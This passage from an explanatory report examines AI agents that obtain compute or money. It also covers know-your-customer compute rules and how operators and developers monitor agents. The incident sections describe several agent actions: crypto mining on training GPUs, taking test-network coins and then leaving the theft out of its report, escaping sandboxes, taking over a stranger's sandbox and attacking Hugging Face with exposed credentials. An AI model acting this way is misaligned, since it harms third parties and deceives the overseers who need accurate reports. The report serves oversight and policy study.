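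The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations came back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the alerts with the training logs and found that they coincided with the agent calling tools and running code. The agent had used some of the GPUs for mining and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside server, though none of its tasks included instructions to do either.

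Alibaba paid for the diverted GPU time. The firewall detected the traffic promptly, but people didn't understand that their own model was responsible until after repeated alerts.

The agent in the second cryptocurrency case was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was using to update a trading program and put several smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, onto a network called Sepolia. The network charges a fee, called gas, for the computation a contract uses, and the agent didn't have enough coins to pay it.

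The agent therefore wrote a program to look for accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public, took coins from one of them, paid the fee and finished the job. It considered whether this was ethical but did not mention taking the coins when it reported back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. OpenAI described the incident in a report on the agent's misbehaviour, which became public in October 2026.

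Sepolia is a test network whose coins have no monetary value, so nobody lost money, and the fee bought very little computing power. The incident is still interesting because the agent couldn't pay the fee itself and used someone else's coins, which would have been theft on a network with real coins.

### A stranger's sandbox on Modal

The case with the most serious consequences began as a test of hacking skills. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of problems that require an agent to break into software and retrieve hidden text. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other.

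They found ways to do both through an internal server that supplied software packages. On 9 July, one agent was searching the internet for solutions when it found an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The application was for a similar set of hacking problems, and the agent hoped an earlier run had left an answer there. It took control of the sandbox but found nothing useful (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). However, it now had a machine outside OpenAI from which it could launch further attacks.

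Modal's chief technology officer said that the company had not been hacked. TechSpot reports that its customer had left open an entry point that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes. The customer would presumably have been billed for any computing time the agent used there. OpenAI also found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the attack on Hugging Face. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two.

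Signs of trouble had appeared weeks before anybody understood them:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others and using the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert, one of several warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 4 July: the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package server. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.
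- 9 July: an agent took over the sandbox on Modal.
- 11 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- 19 July: an alert about unusual use of the package server's credentials led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI therefore took about eleven days after the Modal break-in to work out what its agents had been doing outside the company. The people handling the package server's failure didn't know how significant the earlier messages were. The public learned about the Modal break-in even later, when Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reported it, citing a company executive and two other sources.

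The sandbox itself probably added little computing power. The agents gained more by exchanging messages, which let them pool the computing time that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests. OpenAI was already paying for all of that time. Because the models still ran on OpenAI's machines, the company could stop them by ending the tests, which it started doing on 19 July.

### Who paid and who noticed

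None of these agents opened its own account with a seller and paid honestly for compute. The automatons on Conway Cloud, which pay for hosting from their own wallets, come closest. The table includes their payments as lawful purchases.

| Case | Task | What the agent obtained | Who paid | Who noticed, and how | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful purchase** | | | | | |
| Conway's automatons | Earn enough to keep running | Hosting | The agent's wallet | The host, which sells to agents | Known from the start |
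| **Overspending on an authorised account** | | | | | |
| AWS scan | Index a hobby network | Five servers and duplicates, $6,531 | Operator, $1,894 after a reduction | Operator, from a card charge | About a day |
| 826 Codex tasks | Check a user interface | Model use, estimated at $78,000 | User | User, signal unclear | Unclear |
| Accounting agent | Correct a company's accounts | Over 15,000 paid calls, about $50,000 | The company | Unclear | Unclear, but the spending took under an hour |
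| **Unauthorised taking** | | | | | |
| Codex and the stored keys | Analyse images and videos | 62.2 million tokens, about $453, plus Google model use | Developer | Developer, from the billing dashboard | Unclear |
| ROME | Practise tasks in training | GPU time for mining | Alibaba | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then researchers | Alerts recurred over several runs |
| Sepolia fee | Put contracts on a test network | Coins without monetary value | The account's owner | OpenAI, signal unclear | Unclear |
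| Sandbox on Modal | Solve hacking problems | Control of a customer's sandbox | Presumably the customer | OpenAI, from a credentials alert | About ten days |

The case of the stored keys could go in either of the last two groups. The operator owned the keys and was billed for their use, and OpenAI's support staff treated the charges as ordinary use. But nobody had given the agent those keys for its own work, whereas the AWS operator had deliberately given its agent full access.

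In the cases of purchases and overspending, the sellers had correct records of the customer and, as far as the published accounts show, did not object while the agents were spending. When someone is known to have noticed, it was usually whoever paid. The security alarms in the ROME and Modal cases went off because the agents were attacking systems or sending forbidden traffic, which an agent would not be doing if it rented a server and ran ordinary inference on it.

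### Why the agents did it

Most of the agents were trying too hard to finish a task. The AWS agent rented far more than the scan needed, the accounting agent kept working on one record, and the agent on Sepolia needed money for the last step of its assignment. Nobody had told them to stop when they ran into a limit, and they tried to get around it.

OpenAI's investigation gives the most detailed explanation. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned more to risky strategies the longer they reasoned. OpenAI also found that the research model's training had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test system, and that these attempts had become more common during training.

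Some of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had what they needed. Most already had the hidden text, which they could work out from information online. But they had read that the graders would also check how they found it, so they continued the attack for days in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the extra work gained them nothing.

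Overreach on an assigned task doesn't explain every incident. ROME's mining didn't help with its assigned tasks, and the researchers regarded it as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely. At OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

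AI safety researchers have long predicted this kind of behaviour, reasoning that money, access and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an agent could accumulate them without wanting independence. The OpenAI agents are some evidence for that prediction, though they started from a task that seemed impossible and had influenced one another. No published account describes an agent using what it had obtained to set up a copy of its own model on a rented machine.

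### Cases that nobody has found

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and published. It leaves out purchases that went unnoticed, so it can't show what fraction of such purchases people catch. It also can't show how often agents overspend, because nobody has counted the agents that had access to a payment method and did not overspend.

The known cases are probably unusual in other ways too, because account holders mainly notice an agent from their bills when its spending is large compared with what they expect. Cross reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 worth of tokens a day. On such an account, the $453 that alarmed an independent developer would have looked like a normal day's use.

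Even when people discover an incident, they may take a long time to disclose it. The case of the 826 tasks became public 11 weeks after it happened. A company that can afford the loss may prefer not to disclose it at all. Mandiant did not name the financial company.

The absence of a known case still sets a rough limit on how many such agents there could be. Suppose that *N* unsupervised agents had each been renting machines for a year, and that each had a probability *r* of being recognised in any month. If the chances were independent, nobody would have recognised any of them with probability

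$$(1-r)^{12N}$$

The earlier example of a 1% monthly chance of investigation and a 10% chance that the investigator recognises the agent gives *r* = 0.1%. With 50 agents, there would be a 55% chance that none would be recognised in a year. With 500, the chance would be about 0.25%. On these assumptions, the lack of known cases is good evidence against there being hundreds of such agents, but very weak evidence about whether there are a few dozen. Careless agents, such as the one that introduced itself to DN42, would also be easier to find than careful ones.

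## Know-your-customer rules and compute thresholds

A seller might recognise an unsupervised agent sooner if it had to establish who its customers were and what they wanted the machines for. Banks have long had this kind of know-your-customer (KYC) duty, and governments have considered or adopted versions of it for computing power. Most of these rules apply only when a customer is foreign or uses a very large amount of compute. An agent that rented one server in the name of a domestic company would usually meet neither condition.

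### Why regulate AI through computing power

The rules draw on compute governance, the idea that governments can oversee AI by tracking the hardware it needs. Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms without leaving much trace, but chips are physical objects, and a small number of companies design, make and rent out most of the powerful ones. A government can therefore find the sellers, and the sellers can count what they supply and turn customers away.

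Compute governance also assumes that compute is a reasonable guide to capability. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and that more compute typically produces a more capable model. If so, a government can concentrate on the few customers who use the most and leave everybody else alone.

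Egan and Heim think renting out access to chips gives a government finer control than selling them does. Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control what its owner does with it, but a cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time.

The argument is much stronger for training than for inference. Compute thresholds are meant to exempt small customers, and an agent that rents one server to run an existing model is one of them.

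### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make compute providers run a know-your-customer scheme modelled on the one in banking. It would apply only to customers above a compute threshold, and they suggested setting this at about the amount used to train GPT-4. Outside estimates of that amount are roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2023 only a handful of models had used as much.

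For a customer above the threshold, the provider might have to do the following:

1. Identify the company, including its proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number.
2. Identify its key staff and its "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The record would include each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number.
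3. Compare these details with government registries.
4. Get a general description of what the compute is for, and find out about anyone the customer sublets it to.
5. Watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer who said it was doing inference.
6. Report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government.

The suggested signs of high risk include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. Another is an unclear source of funding, which might apply to a self-funding agent that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet. The provider could then ask for an explanation and withdraw access if it received none.

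A provider can't always tell in advance how much a customer will use, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer running 800 H100s nonstop at 40% utilisation would use about 10²⁵ FLOP a year. That customer would trigger the first warning after a year and the second after about 19 months, and would reach the threshold after two years. A customer with eight H100s would trigger the first warning after a century.

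Egan and Heim expect most customers to need either far less computing power than the threshold or far more, and the largest orders go through a sales team anyway.

In a footnote to their proposal, Egan and Heim consider an AI that seeks more compute on its own, for example to make copies of itself. They recommend making sure that anyone who gets access to compute is a legitimate legal entity. This would be a real obstacle to a model with no operator, but it would do little about an agent acting through a real company, which is a legal entity whether or not anyone there supervises the agent. The full checks would also apply only above the threshold.

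Banking shows that such a law needs enforcement. Egan and Heim write that US regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was penalized $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, but more customers also split up their transactions to avoid being reported.

Customers can also hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners to the Treasury would help. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider checking a domestic customer would therefore get less help from the government than Egan and Heim had hoped.

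### American law up to 2025

For years, US export law barely restricted the rental of computing power. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued an opinion that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud. It confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies' offshore rentals were therefore widely regarded as legal.

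Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the first attempt at a KYC rule for cloud providers to the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The work stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected.

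President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. It set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Commerce Department combined the two duties in a proposed rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it covered US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. They would have had two main tasks:

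- **Identification.** Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify the beneficial owners.
- **Reports on training.** When a provider knew that a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would tell the Commerce Department. The report would give the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and details of the model and the customer's security.

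Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't escape the duty by refusing to look. The department could also use "special measures" to make a provider close a foreign customer's account or refuse to open one.

Much of the identification data the rule would have required resembles what AWS already collects from every customer. The rule would mainly have added information about beneficial owners and a duty to verify customers' identities. The case of Charles Parks, who used several names to defraud two providers, shows why verification matters. But Parks lived in Nebraska, and the rule would have applied only to foreign customers.

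Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none appeared. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it as in "processing consultation", the stage it reached in April 2024. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the basis for the reports on training but left the 2021 order on customer identification in place. CNAS found in June 2026 that American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

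### The rules and bills of 2026

A KYC requirement entered US law in January 2026, but it applies to chip buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case licences for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse these licences.

To qualify for that review, the exporter has to describe the KYC procedures that the recipient will use to keep military users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. It must also list any planned cloud customers that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that the recipient won't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission. An independent American laboratory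 tests samples of the chips before export.

The checks on who uses the hardware are detailed, but they cover only country, military links and blacklists. An AI agent working for an approved Chinese company would pass them as easily as a human employee.

Congress has also tried to give BIS power over rentals themselves. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a "foreign person" who uses controlled hardware over a network from another location, if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed the bill in a Senate committee in August.

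A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that US law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. A provider that reports a suspicious customer may therefore take a legal risk.

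Accounts of the Cloud Security Act differ on whether it would also require identity checks. The press release from Gottheimer's office describes only voluntary reports, but it includes a statement from the co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, that providers would have to verify their users. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also describes a KYC requirement. That matches a January draft in the U.S. Congress (2026), which would have made American providers verify their foreign customers. The drafters may have dropped the requirement before June, or the descriptions may have mixed up two versions.

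A provider that noticed an unsupervised agent might hesitate to hand over the customer's records, so permission to report could matter here too. But as Gottheimer's office describes the bill, it would help only if the customer had links to an adversary.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further than the January one, because it covers data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

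The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control from those places.

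Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several features that make the rule broader than a check at the time of sale:

- It covers later changes. If a data centre bought chips for other customers and then begins serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point.
- It adds up the compute at "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as a single system.
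- A data centre that was already providing this much compute to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt from the licence requirement. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the seller files certain reports.

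The rule responds to those offshore rentals, and Morrison Foerster notes that it makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of some past arrangements. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as materially narrowing the exemption for cloud services through the licence for the chips, though it doesn't entirely reverse the 2009 position.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The November rule defines a significant volume of compute as more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

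$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

At the October transaction price, that many H100s would cost about $18 million a year to rent. If they ran nonstop at 40% utilisation, each doing about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, in a year they would do

$$760 \times 8{,}760 \times 1.4 \times 10^{18} \approx 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties for its developer. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The next table shows how soon two customers with H100s would reach each threshold.

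| Threshold | Source | Eight H100s | 800 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | November 2026 rule | Never, at 1% of the threshold | Immediately, at 106% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | About 100 years | About 1 year |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Egan and Heim's proposal | About 200 years | About 2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | About 1,000 years | About 10 years |

TPP measures how fast the hardware is, while FLOP thresholds apply to the total computation it has done. In a week, 800 H100s would do only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU threshold, but their combined TPP would be above the American TPP threshold.

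A TPP threshold allows fewer chips as chips improve. When a chip supports several number lengths, its TPP is the highest of the possible products. The B300's TPP, roughly 54,000 to 60,000, comes from 4-bit numbers, so between 200 and 220 B300s reach the threshold. The eight-GPU B300 server that can hold Kimi K3 has about 4% of the threshold TPP. Even a Chinese company could rent more than twenty such servers from one foreign data centre without reaching the threshold, if the centre had no other customers of the same kind.

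### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold applies to model developers, not cloud providers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Cloud providers in the EU have cybersecurity duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but no general duty to verify who rents GPUs or to report large training runs.

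Britain also regulates the security of cloud providers but has no general KYC rule for their customers. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the British government favoured light regulation and would be particularly sensitive to the burden of a KYC scheme. In both places, providers must obey financial sanctions, which gives them a reason to compare customers' names with official lists. Those lists name particular people and companies, so an ordinary domestic business would pass the check.

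China comes closest to identifying every customer. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide network access and certain other online services to obtain users' real identities. Large Chinese cloud companies require customers to complete "real-name registration" before using servers in mainland China. Individuals register with an identity document and companies with their business licence, whatever the size of the order.

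Chinese registration gives the authorities a much better record of the legal buyer than an American sign-up form does. But once a company has registered, its agents can order machines under its account, just as its employees can. The authorities would know which company to question if they became suspicious.

### One buyer at two sizes

Suppose an agent rents eight H100s in an American data centre in the name of a small American company, and later expands to 800. The company exists, the account details are accurate, and the bills are paid on time, but nobody at the company is following what the agent does. The next table shows which rules and proposals would affect the rental. For the Chinese rule, the company and the provider are Chinese.

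| Rule or proposal | Status | Main trigger | 8 GPUs | 800 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Academic proposal | Total compute | No | Yes, after about two years |
| 2024 cloud KYC proposal | Not in force | Foreign customer | No | No |
| January 2026 chip rule | In force | Chips going to China or Macau | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign user | No | No |
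| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Links to a US adversary | No | No |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Company from China or another listed country, plus size | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Compute used to train one model | No | Only after about a year's training |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Compute used to train one model | No | Only after about ten years' training |
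| Real-name registration | In force in China | Any customer | Yes | Yes |

None of the American rules on providers applies at either size, because the customer is American. If the company had a Chinese parent and the data centre were in Malaysia, the 800 GPUs would be just over the November rule's threshold, and the data centre would need a licence. With an American parent, the same agent could do the same work on the same machines, and the data centre would only have to establish who owned the company.

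The EU and California thresholds apply regardless of nationality, but only if the agent trains a large model. The EU threshold also requires that somebody offer the model on the European market. Both laws place the legal duty to report on the developer, so they work poorly here, where the developer is a company that doesn't know it has a model to report.

An agent that used the 800 GPUs to run copies of an existing open-weight model would not be training anything. At eight B300s per copy, a hundred servers could hold a hundred copies of Kimi K3 and, on the figures given earlier, serve perhaps 1,000 to 7,000 agents at once. This may be the most worrying use of the machines, and no FLOP threshold in the table covers it. Egan and Heim say they left inference for later work.

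Rules based on the purpose of the computing have little effect in this example. The 2024 proposal singled out training that could help with cyberattacks, and the November rule exempts recommender systems. To apply either one, a provider must rely on the customer's description or on measurements of the workload, and neither reliably shows who initiated the work.

None of the rules requires the provider to establish whether a human is in charge. The closest are checks on legal entities and beneficial owners, which identify who owns a company but not who supervises its software. If someone becomes suspicious, the provider can call one of the people named in these checks, and one call might be enough to stop an overreaching agent.

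Providers could easily ask whether an AI agent will use the machines, since AWS's quota form already has a field for the intended use. But honest companies rent machines for agents every day, so a "yes" would do little to identify suspicious customers. A company might also wrongly believe that it was supervising the agent. And if an agent filled in the form itself, the provider would be relying on that agent to answer truthfully.

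### Objections and replies

#### Privacy

KYC rules would give governments sensitive information about companies and their work. Allison and Triolo describe fears in Europe, partly due to the 2013 revelations about US surveillance, that American providers would pass on trade secrets. A group of French experts told President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and could reinforce US dominance of AI.

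Egan and Heim reply that a provider can measure compute from its own billing records, without reading a customer's code or data. That keeps the workload private, but the provider would still collect home addresses and identity numbers. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would then only need to confirm that a report had been made.

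Privacy also limits what the checks can achieve, because a scheme that does more to protect customers' privacy has to rely more on their honesty. Egan and Heim concede that a provider often can't verify what a customer says about its plans.

#### Cost to small firms

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called KYC costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services on a large scale. It wanted the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order and promote better security practices instead. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the goal of keeping malicious foreign users off American servers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but it also thought the proposed solutions would not work. The costs could be large if banking is a guide. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions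 spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022.

Egan and Heim reply that, because their threshold is high, only a few large providers and their biggest customers would have to take part, and all of them could easily afford it. This is a good defence of their scheme, but not of the 2024 proposal, which required providers to identify foreign customers of any size.

A compute threshold high enough to spare small firms the cost of compliance would also exempt an AI agent renting only eight GPUs. Egan and Heim suggest a possible compromise: light identity checks for all cloud customers and full investigation only above the threshold. The light checks would mainly improve records of who the legal buyer is.

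#### Customers moving abroad

If American providers alone had to check their customers, some customers would switch to foreign providers. Egan and Heim accept that this could weaken the American industry and leave the government knowing less. They recommend agreeing on common rules with other countries that have many data centres, as governments did to combat money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused.

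The November rule already uses some of that leverage by applying to foreign data centres that want advanced chips based on American technology. It is too new for anyone to know how well it works, but the difficulty of tracing Megaspeed's chips gives some reason for doubt. An international system built around Chinese ownership would still provide no grounds for stopping an agent working for a domestic firm.

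#### Thresholds overtaken by efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP today would need the following amount in four years:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

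Eight H100s could do that in about 15 months.

Egan and Heim reply that governments should review the threshold regularly. Governments might lower it as training became more efficient, or raise it if society got better at handling the risks. But every reduction subjects more customers to the rules, which weakens the argument that the scheme affects only a few rich companies. At 10²³ FLOP, a provider would have to investigate anyone who kept a single H100 server busy for a year.

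Efficiency is a less serious problem if the aim is to monitor the most advanced developers, who will probably keep using as much compute as they can get. It matters more if the aim is to detect an agent that only needs a model good enough to earn money and avoid mistakes. Such an agent may not have to train anything if an existing open-weight model is good enough.

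## Monitoring autonomous agents

Companies that sell computing power to an agent are less likely to find out whether anyone is directing it than those who deal with the agent itself, such as the developer that serves its model, the operator that holds its budget, and the platforms and websites where it acts. These parties see what the agent does as well as what it rents.

### Who sees what

If an agent uses a closed model, the model runs on the developer's servers. At each step the agent's program sends the model a record of the work so far, and the model returns the next action, such as a command to rent a machine. The developer can therefore see the goal, the command and usually the seller's reply, and it can stop the agent by closing the account. The developer doesn't always look, though, and under some business contracts it keeps no copy of the customer's traffic.

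The operator may see less of the agent's reasoning, but it knows what task it set, so it is usually the only observer that can recognise a purchase as unwanted when nothing else is wrong with it.

A platform where the agent works, such as a freelance marketplace, can record an account and its activity there. Other websites can record only requests and a network address.

| Observer | Agent uses the developer's service | Agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server |
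|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Goal, reasoning and commands | Nothing |
| Operator | Task, budget and logs | The same, if there is an operator |
| Company renting out the machine | Account, hours of use and load for any machine the agent rents | The same, plus the load from the model itself |
| Platform where the agent works | The agent's account and its actions there | The same |
| Other websites | Requests and a network address | The same |

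The change in the first row matters most. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files and has no further connection with the machines that run them, so it can't read what the agent is doing and has no account to close. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, write that no intermediary can monitor agents that people run locally, and suggest relying on reports from whoever the agents deal with. Agents on rented hardware are slightly easier to monitor because the provider is a kind of intermediary, but what the provider can measure looks like any other customer's inference.

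### What a developer can do inside its own company

Developers can monitor agents most fully when the agents run on the developers' own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because it had failed in ways the company's earlier tests did not cover. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access after it improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole runs, and gave users more visibility and control. Monitoring whole runs helps catch purchases of computing power, since several small rentals may each seem reasonable even if their total does not.

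OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with several automated layers. Probes monitor the model's internal activity, other AI models review and investigate its behaviour, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which would include tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks stress-testing the system as it stood in July and reported several new vulnerabilities in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

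Monitors of this kind often review an agent's actions afterwards instead of blocking them. If the agent has rented a server, that may be soon enough, because somebody can still switch the server off. But it may be too late if the agent has already used the server to start another agent that doesn't depend on the developer's model.

### The operator's controls

An operator can set most of its limits before the agent starts:

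1. **Separate credentials.** The agent gets its own keys, which work only for the services its task requires. The log then shows which agent did what, and the operator can cancel one agent's access without stopping everything else. Keys for other work stay somewhere the agent can't read, which the developer in the Codex case had not arranged.
2. **A spending ceiling that stops the work.** The seller or payment company refuses further charges once the agent reaches the limit. A ceiling that only sends an email is an alert.
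3. **Approval for new accounts.** A person has to agree before the agent opens an account, adds a payment method, creates another key or requests a larger quota.
4. **Alerts on new machines.** The operator gets a message when a machine starts, and keeps the log where the agent can't delete it.
5. **An expiry date.** The credentials stop working when the task should have finished, unless somebody renews them.

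Spending limits have to be enforced outside the agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that books flights. A user could give it a card number and tell it to stay within a budget, but then the budget depends on the model following instructions. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, points out that the agent behind the $6,531 AWS bill had neither a cost ceiling nor a required human approval step.

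Many companies have some of these controls but not all. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports on a survey of how 107 companies control their agents' spending. Thirty per cent used caps or throttling built into their AI platform, and 25% had built their own gateway to intercept runaway agents. Another quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models, which lowers the bill without capping it. The other 21% only checked logs or similar records afterwards. Size made little difference, with 18% of companies with at least 10,000 employees relying on such records, compared with 23% of smaller ones. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

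If an agent asks for permission fifty times a day, the person answering will probably stop reading the requests. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complicated, and to trust automated systems more than they should. An operator might therefore do better to require approval only for a few important steps, such as opening an account, and set a spending limit for routine purchases.

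### Why a later bill is a weak alarm

The amount an agent can spend before anyone stops it depends mainly on delay:

$$\text{spending before a stop} \approx \text{spending rate} \times (\text{reporting delay} + \text{reaction time})$$

The eight-GPU server that can hold Kimi K3 costs $86.80 an hour. If an activity log alert leads someone to switch it off within ten minutes, the operator loses about $14. If the operator first notices the server in AWS's billing console a day later, the loss is about $2,100. If nobody notices until the monthly invoice, the loss could be more than $60,000, and the agent will have had the server for a month.

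Even a quick alert may be too slow for some agents. The accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record spent about $50,000 an hour, so ten minutes would have cost over $8,000. A $500 ceiling would have stopped it in 36 seconds. Churchill also uses this case to argue for a limit that halts the agent and passes the problem to a person.

Overspending can also go unnoticed until somebody compares the bill with what they expected to pay. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon spent $1.8 million using Claude to match author records with product listings. The job went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000, and Amazon took five months to notice. Amazon sells cost-control tools through AWS, so it can't have lacked them. The published account doesn't suggest that an agent decided to spend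 the money, but an agent's spending could have gone unnoticed in the same budget for just as long.

Cost figures can also be too high. In July 2026, a fault at AWS showed some customers estimated bills of billions of dollars for a few cents' worth of use (Shanklin, 2026, *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike*). A spending limit that relied on those estimates would have shut down legitimate work. Counting servers is more reliable here because AWS logs server launches within minutes, whatever the billing system estimates.

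None of this helps much with an abandoned self-funding agent, because the alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads. Someone other than the operator then has to recognise the agent.

### IDs for AI systems

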